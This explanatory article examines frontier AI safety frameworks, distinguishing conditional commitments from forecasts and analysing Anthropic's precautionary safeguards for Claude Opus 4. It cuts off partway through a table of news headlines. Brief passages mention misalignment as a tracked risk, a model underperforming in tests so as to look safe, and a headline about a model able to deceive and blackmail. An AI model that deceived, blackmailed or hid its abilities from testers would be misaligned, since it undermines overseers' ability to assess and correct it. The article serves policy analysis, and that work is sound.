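# Contingency plans and forecasts in frontier AI safety frameworks

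## What frontier safety frameworks are, and how a plan differs from a forecast

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its most capable models. At least a dozen companies have published one. Much of the content is written as "if" sentences. A typical one, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that if "a model under development reaches a Critical capability threshold", safeguards are required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or scale of harm, such as limits on who may use a model or tighter security around it.

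OpenAI's sentence is a rule that the company will act if its models become this dangerous. It isn't a prediction that they probably will, because an "if" clause gives no probability. Reading it as a prediction is still understandable, since companies seldom write rules for events they consider impossible, and OpenAI included some outright predictions in the same document.

### The parts of a framework

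METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contain safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine define capability thresholds, nine set the timing of tests, and eight give conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's framework, for example, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives novices with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could have done with 2021 tools. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat,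 or when it can run the whole process of making a biological threat through laboratory equipment without a human.

OpenAI runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, during development and again before release. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability, because a dangerous model that underperformed in testing would look safe. The company then uses the results to determine whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model at High needs strong security during development and effective safeguards before release. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a model at Critical, so the rule in all three areas is to halt further development until it has.

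When tests are inconclusive, a developer may apply safeguards before anyone has shown that a model crossed the threshold. This is precautionary activation. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models during 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons.

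Frameworks also contain decision rules. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, judge whether the company has assessed its risks adequately. So insiders at both companies decide whether the trigger, the "if" part of the sentence, has occurred. Some triggers leave them more room for judgement than others. One test for Critical self-improvement is whether a jump between model generations, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. Deciding whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice takes more judgement, because it can't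 be checked against dates.

The frameworks mostly address large-scale harms. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, nearly all cover cyberattacks, and six cover AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Unlike the others, the framework from the Canadian company Cohere deals with more everyday harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

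OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The company must be able to trace a causal path from the model to severe harm, and to measure the ability that would cause it. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of these criteria is a probability, so OpenAI has to be able to explain how the harm would happen, but it can track a danger it thinks quite unlikely. The company considers likelihood later, when it judges whether a model is safe enough to release with its safeguards in place.

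### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which describes the company's processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks.

Governments then took up the practice. On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to voluntary commitments. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. Four more companies signed later.

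In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China, had published none, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Bengio and colleagues noted that the number of companies with a framework had still more than doubled within the year.

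The frameworks change often enough that a quotation needs a version number. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions in under three years, including a full rewrite in February 2026. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it.

### Five kinds of statement about the future

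A plan is a statement of what someone intends to do, and a contingency plan makes the action depend on an event that may never happen. A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when to expect it. Several other kinds of statement are similar to these two and often appear beside them. For example, hospital managers preparing for a power cut might write all five sentences in the right-hand column below (the numbers are invented).

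| Kind of statement | What it is | The hospital's version |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | How likely an event is, or when to expect it | "There is a 2% chance that the mains supply fails for more than an hour this year." |
| Conditional forecast | How likely one event is if another happens | "If the mains supply fails, there is a 95% chance that the generators start within a minute." |
| Scenario | A possible course of events, with no probability unless the author states one | "A storm brings down the line at 2 a.m., and one of the two generators does not start." |
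| Planning assumption | A figure or event that planners take as given so that they can size their preparations | "The power cut lasts three days." |
| Conditional commitment | A promise of the form "if X happens, we will do Y" | "If the mains supply fails, we will postpone all planned surgery." |

The planning assumption is probably the easiest to misread. Hospital managers can store three days' fuel without believing that power cuts last that long. Most cuts may be over in minutes. The managers chose three days because that much fuel covers nearly any cut they can imagine, and because people would die if it ran out. A local newspaper headline saying "Hospital expects three-day blackout" would mistake their plan for a prediction.

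A conditional forecast can be misread in a similar way. The 95% in the table refers to the generators, but someone who remembers only the number may think that a power cut is nearly certain.

A plan and a forecast also fail in different ways. If the mains supply goes down and the surgeons carry on with routine operations, the hospital has broken its commitment, but its forecast may still have been good, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. If the lights stay on all year, the managers have kept their commitment without doing anything, and an outsider learns almost nothing about whether they would have acted on it in an outage. What a plan reveals about its author's private estimate of the odds depends on what the preparations cost and how bad the event would be.

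Developers mix these kinds of statement. OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical threshold is a conditional commitment. Its account of what might follow at that level in biology, where a new agent could kill millions, is a scenario. The entry for the High threshold is closer to a conditional forecast, because OpenAI associates models of that ability with a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terrorism, though it does not quantify the increase. The introduction contains a forecast about systems that "will soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". A reader can correctly cite that line as OpenAI's expectation in April 2025, but not the millions of deaths, which OpenAI describes only as a possibility.

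Anthropic's policy has something close to a planning assumption. To define its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, the company imagines a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and asks whether a model could replace the rare specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. The policy also includes a forecast among its reasons for a plan. Anthropic describes a world in which one developer pauses for safety while less careful rivals continue. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". This is a very loose judgement of probability, since a 10% chance might be likely enough to prepare for if preparing is easy.

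The separation between plans and forecasts is easier to see in work from outside the companies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios and forecasts to help policymakers judge the range of possible outcomes. It describes the companies' frameworks separately, as documents about how developers plan to manage risk.

### Other readings, and who depends on them

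A plan can also be read as a promise. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A plan can be an admission, since a company that prepares for its product to assist a biological attack concedes that the product might do so. It can also be publicity, because a company that warns that its model may soon be dangerous also tells customers and investors that the model will be powerful. One document can be all three, and the strength of its promises can vary from page to page. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

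A journalist may report that a company "expects" something when it has only written a rule, or may just as easily dismiss a real forecast as boilerplate and miss the story. Investors would like to know how likely a threshold is to keep a product off the market, but a framework typically states only what the company will do if the threshold is reached. A court may need to establish both what a company believed and what it undertook to do. A forecast is direct evidence of the company's beliefs, but a conditional commitment is much better evidence of what it undertook.

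Regulators rely on the documents most heavily, now that California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explain that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar arrangements. But an official can check a conditional commitment only if the trigger is clear enough to recognise, and there are reasons to doubt that the triggers are. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks with "weak teeth", partly because some lack quantitative thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)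 graded twelve frameworks on what they commit each company to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria range from how a company identifies risks to how it governs them.

European officials have a further reason not to mistake a threshold for a forecast. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached, so a framework that follows the code will always describe a danger beyond the present model.

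## The if-then proposal: what a conditional commitment says about probability

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of conditional commitments in 2023 and set out the general case for them in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. Under what he calls an if-then commitment, if a model has some dangerous capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place and must delay the model until they are ready. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such commitments as a key part of developers' frameworks.

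Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no relevant expertise. Once a model can give such coaching, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that help. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

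The 10% in this example is the chance that an attacker succeeds with the model's help. Karnofsky uses it to define how capable a model has to be to meet the trigger. He gives no figure for how likely anyone is to build such a model.

### One promise for people who disagree

People in AI policy disagreed sharply in 2024 about whether such a model was near, but Karnofsky argued that they could still accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous ability soon will expect the commitment to bring important safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in the distant future, or never, will expect the commitment to require little beyond testing for it. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, made the same argument and called the approach "worldview-agnostic".

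The agreement has limits, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Tests can probably never rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, so people who think the risk is huge and imminent may find any such commitment too lax. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh an innovation's benefits and drawbacks in advance. Karnofsky also has a personal stake, since he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers can still test most of his argument themselves by working out what the promise means.

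### Promises, predictions and open questions

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle sorted the things people do with words into five classes, two of which matter for safety frameworks. Commissives, such as promises and vows, commit the speaker to a future action and express an intention. Searle counted predictions among the assertives, which he then called "representatives". Assertives commit the speaker to the truth of a claim and express a belief.

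He explained the difference with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the end the two lists are identical. But suppose the man took pork chops when he should have taken bacon. If the detective wrote "bacon", he can correct his mistake by crossing the word out. The shopper can't correct his by editing his list, because the mistake is in what he bought.

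A developer whose forecast turns out wrong should revise it. If it predicted that no model would reach a threshold before 2028, and one reaches it in 2026, it should change the prediction. Breaking a conditional commitment is a failure of conduct, so a developer that promised safeguards at the threshold and released a model without them can't repair the failure by rewriting the promise afterwards.

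A list's wording doesn't always show which kind it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. The sentence "We will have strong security in place before any model reaches the threshold" is similarly ambiguous. The company may be forecasting how fast its engineers will work, or it may be making a promise. People can withdraw a forecast on their own, but they normally need the other party's permission to withdraw a promise. When a company publishes a promise, it is hard to say who the other party is.

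The developer neither promises nor asserts X, the condition in the "if" clause. Robert Stalnaker, in *Indicative Conditionals* (1975), argued that a sentence like "if the butler did it, he used an ice pick" is appropriate only while the butler's guilt is an open question in the conversation. He named contingency planning among the main uses of such sentences. So a developer that writes "if a model reaches this threshold" is treating it as possible that a model might do so.

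This is a very low bar, since an event with a one-in-a-million chance is still possible. Whether it is met may also depend more on the audience than on the speaker. For Stalnaker, what counts as open depends on what the people in a conversation jointly take for granted, which may differ from what any one of them believes. A chief executive who privately thinks a threshold can't be reached can still write a rule for it, because staff and regulators have not ruled it out.

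English has another form, "if X happened, we would do Y", for possibilities the speaker doesn't expect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a conditional commitment whose trigger is a change of mind that he evidently doesn't expect, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast that Anthropic will stop.

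Some developers set the same low bar for choosing which dangers to cover. Like OpenAI, one developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks for a causal pathway to the catastrophe rather than a probability. But it also asks for at least one threat scenario that testers could simulate.

A trigger can also be numerically exact without including a probability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) proposes that companies devote a quarter of their computing power to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 169. An official could check such a trigger far more easily than a phrase like "meaningful help", but neither 205 nor 25% is an estimate of how likely a model is to reach that score.

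### Why mention the danger at all?

This analysis may seem too generous to developers, because people don't normally bring up a possibility unless it matters. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to follow certain maxims, including "Be relevant". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry, a driver says she is low on petrol, and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. She will assume that the station is open, although nobody said so, because the reply would otherwise be useless to her. A reader of a safety framework might likewise assume that the company wouldn't mention a model that helps terrorists unless such a model were a realistic prospect.

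Some evidence suggests that people do reason like this. In *Conditionals and testimony* (2020), Collins, Krzyżanowska and colleagues ran ten experiments on how hearing a conditional changes people's beliefs. One starting intuition was that someone who expects a sunny day and hears "If it rains today, then you'll get wet" will come to think rain more likely. But a conditional can also make its "if" clause seem less likely. An applicant who feels certain of a job may lose confidence when a friend on the selection panel says, "If you get the job, then we will be able to collaborate." The researchers report that behavioural data support their intuitions. Listeners seem to use what they know about the speaker and the situation, and there is no fixed rule for getting from "if X" to a probability of X.

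People more reliably infer a link between the two halves of the sentence. Krzyżanowska, Collins and Hahn (2020), in *that P is relevant for Q*, asked 175 people questions such as how likely a hospital patient was to recover if he had malaria, and how likely if he did not. On an 11-point scale, the gap between the two answers averaged 0.02 among people who had read no conditional, and 2.95 among people who had read one speaker's statement that the patient would recover well if he had malaria. These conditionals were statements of fact, so the results are only indirect evidence about promises, but they suggest that people mainly infer from "if X, then Y" that X makes a difference to Y.

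Karnofsky's method for choosing triggers gives the objection more support. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, listed five criteria, one of which is that the ability "might emerge relatively soon". If developers choose their triggers this way, an ability's inclusion on the list is evidence of how near they think it is. The evidence is weak, though. Karnofsky called predicting future abilities a "fraught exercise" and gave no dates or odds. His other criteria concern how much damage the ability could do, how hard the safeguards are to build, and whether anyone can describe the danger and test for it.

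How much the mention of a danger reveals about its probability depends on why the speaker mentioned it. If a friend lends you her car and says, "If the brakes fail, use the handbrake," you would ask what is wrong with the brakes. The same sentence in the owner's manual would not worry most drivers, because manufacturers cover failures that most drivers will never meet. A safety framework is closer to the manual. A company may include a danger because it would be terrible, because the safeguards take years, or because a code of practice asks the company to describe a level that its models have not reached. Some critics would add that companies include dangers because frightening warnings are good publicity.

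A company's mention of a danger is therefore weak evidence that it considers the danger more than negligible. The absence of a number is just as hard to interpret. Under Grice's maxims, speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires but avoid claims they lack evidence for, and these two aims can conflict. A company that publishes no probability may be withholding an alarming estimate, or it may have no estimate worth publishing.

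### Why the probability cancels out

The main reason a promise reveals so little about the odds is arithmetical. Suppose that a developer will pay for safeguards only if the trigger occurs. Let P(X) be the chance that it does. Let K be what the safeguards would cost at that point, including any delay to the model, and let B be the value of the harm that the developer expects them to prevent. On average, the promise is then worth

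P(X) × B − P(X) × K = P(X) × (B − K).

P(X) multiplies both the cost, K, and the benefit, B, so as long as it is above zero, whether the promise is worth making depends only on whether B is larger than K. Suppose the safeguards would cost $2 billion and prevent $50 billion of harm. Someone who puts P(X) at 50% values the promise at $24 billion, and someone who puts it at 0.1% values it at $48 million. They disagree by a factor of 500 about how much the promise matters, but both should want the developer to make it, as in Karnofsky's compromise.

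An outsider who thinks the developer is sincere can therefore conclude that it believes B exceeds K, meaning that the promised action would be worth taking if a model became dangerous. The outsider can't infer P(X), because the developer would have made the same promise at almost any value of it.

The first of two complications is that a promise can bring immediate rewards. Suppose a company would gain $50 million in goodwill by making a promise, but would lose $5 billion overall if it ever had to keep it. If the company plans to keep its word, the promise makes financial sense only if it puts the chance of the trigger below 1% ($50 million divided by $5 billion). An outsider who knew these figures should take the promise as a sign that the company thinks the danger is unlikely.

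The other complication is that developers act on test results, which can be misleading. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky pointed out that a model may look weaker than it is because the testers prompted it badly, or stronger than it is because it has memorised similar tasks. After a false alarm, the developer incurs K without preventing any harm. Acting on a positive test is worthwhile only if the chance that the ability is real, given that result, is above K/B, which is 4% with the figures above.

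P(X) matters again here, because someone who thought the ability almost impossible would also distrust a test that seemed to find it. But 4% is a low standard, which helps explain why a developer might sensibly activate safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Karnofsky also suggested that developers leave a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near.

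### What spending in advance reveals

The probability no longer cancels if a developer spends money before anyone knows whether the disaster will come. Meteorologists use the cost-loss rule for such decisions. Suppose a fruit grower can pay $1,000 to heat an orchard tonight, and a frost would destroy $20,000 of fruit. Heating saves money on average if the chance of frost is above $1,000 divided by $20,000, or 5%. The grower pays for the fuel whether or not the frost comes, so the chance of frost affects the expected benefit of heating but not its cost.

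AI safeguards are unlikely to prevent all of the harm, so the rule needs one more term. Let C be the yearly cost of preparing, L the loss if the disaster happens, r the fraction of that loss that preparation averts, and p the chance of the disaster in a given year without the preparations. Preparing pays when p × r × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C / (rL).

Suppose a company spends $200 million a year on safeguards against a $100 billion disaster and expects them to avert half of the loss. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance of the disaster each year is at least $200 million divided by $50 billion, which is 0.4%, or about once in 250 years. If the company weighs costs and benefits in this way, its spending shows that it thinks the chance is at least that high. The spending doesn't show how much higher, because a company that believed the chance was 40% would also find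 the safeguards worth buying.

The bound moves a great deal when the assumptions change. In every row of this table, the safeguards avert half of the loss.

| Case | Net cost per year | Loss the company counts | Lowest yearly chance at which preparing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $200 million | $100 billion | 0.4% |
| The company bears only a tenth of the loss | $200 million | $10 billion | 4% |
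| The plan also earns $150 million a year in reputation or legal compliance | $50 million | $100 billion | 0.1% |
| The plan also earns $200 million a year | nothing | $100 billion | no lower bound |
| The disaster is as costly as COVID-19 | $200 million | $13.8 trillion | about 0.003% |

In the second row, victims, insurers and governments bear nine-tenths of the damage. If the company cares only about its own money, spending $200 million implies that it believes the danger is at least 4% a year, which ought to worry people. If its managers also care about everyone else's losses, the same spending implies only 0.4%. An outsider therefore has to judge the company's motives before drawing any definite conclusion about its beliefs from the spending.

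The rows on reputation and compliance are probably the most relevant to real companies. A developer that wins customers by looking careful, or that would break the law by cutting its safety team, may have good reason to spend the money even if it thinks the disaster will never happen. If these benefits are worth $200 million a year, they cover the plan's cost, and an outsider can't infer anything about p from the developer's decision to fund it.

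The last row uses an estimate of global economic output lost to COVID-19 that Karnofsky cites in his Carnegie Endowment paper. For a loss that large, the spending is worthwhile even if the disaster is expected only once in about 35,000 years. So if a company spends modestly to prepare for something as bad as a pandemic, that is almost no evidence that it thinks the event is likely. The other rows use $100 billion because Karnofsky looked for dangers with a nontrivial chance of doing at least that much damage.

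He also explained the logic of the rule, which is that the cheaper a safeguard is, the less anyone needs to show that the danger is likely or severe. He would leave easy safeguards out of conditional commitments, because a developer can adopt them as soon as the risk seems "even somewhat plausible". For harder ones, he counted the delay or loss of useful applications as a cost, which can be much larger than the safety budget. If the invented company's safeguards also turned away legitimate users whose work was worth $800 million a year, C would be $1 billion and the bound would rise from 0.4% to 2%.

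Outsiders rarely know any of these figures well. A company may publish its safety spending but not how much it spent on one danger, and its own staff may be guessing at r and L. The rule still helps readers avoid bad inferences. For example, trying a few values of L shows that a $200 million budget is weak evidence that a company expects a catastrophe.

### Lead time, and the difference between ability and harm

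Developers have to start work on a conditional commitment before its trigger occurs, because many of the safeguards take years to put in place. As of 2024, Karnofsky wrote, nobody knew how to make models refuse dangerous requests reliably without also making them refuse nearly everything else. Protecting model weights from theft requires many separate practices, and a weakness in one can make the others ineffective.

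A company that means to keep its promise therefore has to make a forecast. Karnofsky imagined managers reasoning that they expect models with the dangerous ability in N years, and so must hire enough people now to have the safeguards ready by then. He quoted Anthropic's statement that several of its teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level. Because the promise itself contains no date, a journalist who wants to know what a company expects would learn more by asking for the value of N than by studying the "if" clause.

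Suppose that strong security takes three years to build and that tests give six months' warning. To avoid a delay, the company has to start work two and a half years before the warning comes. If it waits, its own rule will oblige it to hold the model back until the security is finished, so it has a commercial reason to prepare. If spending $600 million over the three years would avoid a delay costing $20 billion, the spending pays for itself once the chance of building a model with the dangerous ability in that time is above 3%. The company's managers could believe the chance is that high and still doubt that anyone would ever use the model to hurt people.

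These are separate probabilities, and the chance of disaster is one multiplied by the other:

P(harm) = P(X) × P(harm given X).

Karnofsky wrote, "No AI risk is only about AI". In the weapons example, a disaster requires a capable model and also someone who wants to cause mass death, gets past whatever controls exist, obtains the materials and carries out the plan. Karnofsky noted that few people have the expertise to make such weapons and that fewer still would want to. Tight controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might also make the weapons infeasible even with expert advice.

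Suppose two companies are each considering the $200 million safety programme. One thinks there is a 50% chance that a model reaches the threshold this year, and a 1% chance of disaster if that happens without the safeguards. The other puts these chances at 1% and 50%. Both therefore estimate a 0.5% chance of disaster without the safeguards, which is just above the 0.4% bound, so both buy them. An outsider who sees only their identical budgets can't tell how much they disagree about whether a model will reach the threshold and how dangerous that would be.

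The difference matters once a model reaches the threshold. P(X) is then 100%, so the chance of harm equals the chance of harm given X. Without the safeguards, this is 1% at the first company and 50% at the second. A headline reporting that disaster was now likely would be wrong about the first company but fair about the second.

### When the disaster never comes

Suppose the company in the original example spends its $200 million a year on safeguards for a decade and there is no disaster. That would not refute the plan or show that the $2 billion was wasted, as critics may claim, just as a house that doesn't burn down does not show that its owner was wrong to buy fire insurance. If the chance of disaster was 0.4% a year without the safeguards, the chance of ten years without a disaster was already about 96%.

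The quiet decade is also little help in deciding whether 0.4% was the right estimate. Ten quiet years had about a 96% chance if the annual risk was 0.4%, and a 99.6% chance if it was ten times lower, so the outcome hardly favors either estimate. A forecast of 30% a year allowed less than a 3% chance of ten quiet years, and anyone who made it should admit a mistake. The lack of a disaster can therefore be strong evidence against a confident forecast while giving almost no reason to reject a plan for an unlikely event.

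The company might add that its safeguards prevented the disaster. That could be true, but a company could say the same about a useless precaution, so the claim needs evidence, such as records of serious attempts that the safeguards stopped.

A plan can still be criticized if it didn't make sense given what people could have known when they made it, for example because it was too expensive for the risk. If preparing was worth the money only when the chance of disaster was above 20% a year, and no informed estimate at the time was higher than 1%, the plan was a bad use of money, even if the disaster later happened.

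A plan is also hard to justify if its safeguards don't work. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes the usual check, red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave and approve the safeguards only if they can't. If the testers find that the invented company's measures would avert 5% of the loss instead of 50%, the bound rises from 0.4% to 4%, and the spending may no longer be justified.

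Sometimes it would have been better to wait. Karnofsky gave the example of AI that is good at fraud. The first incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection, so the losses never become very large. He thought conditional commitments a poor fit for harms that build up over many smaller incidents, which people can notice and respond to along the way. A commitment is more useful where the first incident could be a catastrophe.

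A trigger is also faulty if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. The tests companies ran in 2024 were mostly much easier than the dangerous task itself, so a model that failed them was clearly safe, but one that passed might or might not be dangerous. Karnofsky proposed that each trigger come with a "limit eval", the hardest practical test. For the weapons example, the model might have to guide an amateur through every step of a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeds, the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has crossed the threshold. Without such a test, a company can keep claiming indefinitely that its model has not crossed it.

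Finally, the developer may not do what it promised. Outsiders need to read the exceptions before they accuse anyone of this, because Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause. The clause would release a developer if a rival that had made no such commitment was close to building a more capable model. A company that uses such a clause has kept to the letter of its framework, although the public may have expected a stronger promise. If there is no such clause, and a model crosses the threshold and the company sells it without the safeguards, the company has broken its commitment, whether or not anyone is harmed.

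## Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most advanced model at the time, with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections."

At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a scheme it reworked in February 2026. Every earlier model had run under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 added classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft by groups such as criminal hackers and terrorists. A model required ASL-3 if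 it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company said it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and was adding the safeguards "as a precautionary measure". It said it would keep testing and might return to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

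Anthropic had made part of this decision before it saw the results. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay under ASL-2, but it had improved on some of the relevant tests. Anthropic therefore decided to put its next top-tier model under ASL-3 even if nobody had shown that this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected to need time to fix their faults. In the report, Anthropic also forecast that models in the near future "face an increasing risk of meeting this threshold". A reader can fairly cite Anthropic as expecting some model to meet the threshold soon, but not as finding that Claude Opus 4 had met it.

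### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that reached the threshold, and also for one that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. This is a rule-out trigger, meaning that the safeguards start when the developer can no longer show that the model is safe without them. A rule-in trigger would start them only once someone had shown that the model was dangerous.

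The two triggers require different tests. Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, describes rule-out tests as those a model must fail for the company to be confident that the model lacks an ability. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually need trials with human participants. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests for Claude Opus 4, so it was unlikely to prove that the model was dangerous.

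In one small trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 or more would indicate a significant additional risk. The ratio was within the acceptable range and every plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. Both averages had a margin of 13 points, and an average of 22% in the internet group would have pushed the ratio above 2.8.

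The model scored slightly above 80%, Anthropic's threshold for ruling danger in, on one of two long virology tasks. It scored 72% on the other, in a middle range that called for more testing. Outside experts found that it increased the risk at some stages of making a weapon but made critical errors at others. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 knowledge questions, well short of the 27 that would have worried the company and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had got from its tests to its conclusion. No single result settles that question, and the company seems to have given more weight to a general improvement over Sonnet 3.7 than to any one score.

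### Why a 10% chance can be enough

Anthropic could have made either of two mistakes. If it added safeguards to a model that didn't need them, it would pay for extra computing, which it described as moderate, and its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate scientists, but it could reverse the mistake by switching the classifiers off. If it left the safeguards off a model that needed them, someone might steal the model's weights or use the model to build a weapon, and the company could not undo either. Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on the scale of the second mistake. Kaplan said that most terrorist attacks might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID killed millions.

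Suppose a company tests its model on a scale of 0 to 100, where a true score above 50 means the model is dangerous. The model scores 40, with a 95% range of 25 to 55 for its true score. If the errors follow a bell curve and the company had no strong expectation beforehand, there is about a 10% chance that the true score is above 50.

Suppose also that the safeguards would cost $20 million in total until the question is settled. If the model is dangerous, they would prevent $1 billion of harm on average, for example by removing a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. With a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected benefit is $100 million, five times the cost. The company should add the safeguards if that chance is above 2%, even if it thinks the model is probably safe. If adding them meant delaying the model at a cost of $300 million, the chance would have to be above 30%, so 10%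 would no longer be enough.

Whether safeguards start depends on the precision of the test as well as on the model. If the company requires 95% confidence, a rule-out trigger starts the safeguards at any score above about 37, and a rule-in trigger starts them only above about 63. A model that scores between these numbers gets safeguards only under the rule-out trigger. With a more precise test, accurate to within 5 points, this range would shrink to between 46 and 54, and the company could clear a model that scored 40. A precautionary activation may therefore reflect the quality of the tests more than the danger of the model.

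### What the news made of it

None of the four headlines in the table below contains the word "precautionary", though NBC DFW, the website of a Texas television station, included the idea in its first lines. Crouse's TechRepublic headline, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025), conveys preparation for something that may come later. *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (Axios, 2025) changes the meaning most clearly.

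| Outlet | Headline | How it described the safeguards | Precaution or finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC DFW | "Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk of users developing weapons" | Anthropic was acting "as a precaution" and had not determined whether the model crossed the line | Precaution |
| TechRepublic | "Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules" | Tighter security "to mitigate potential misuse" | Precaution |
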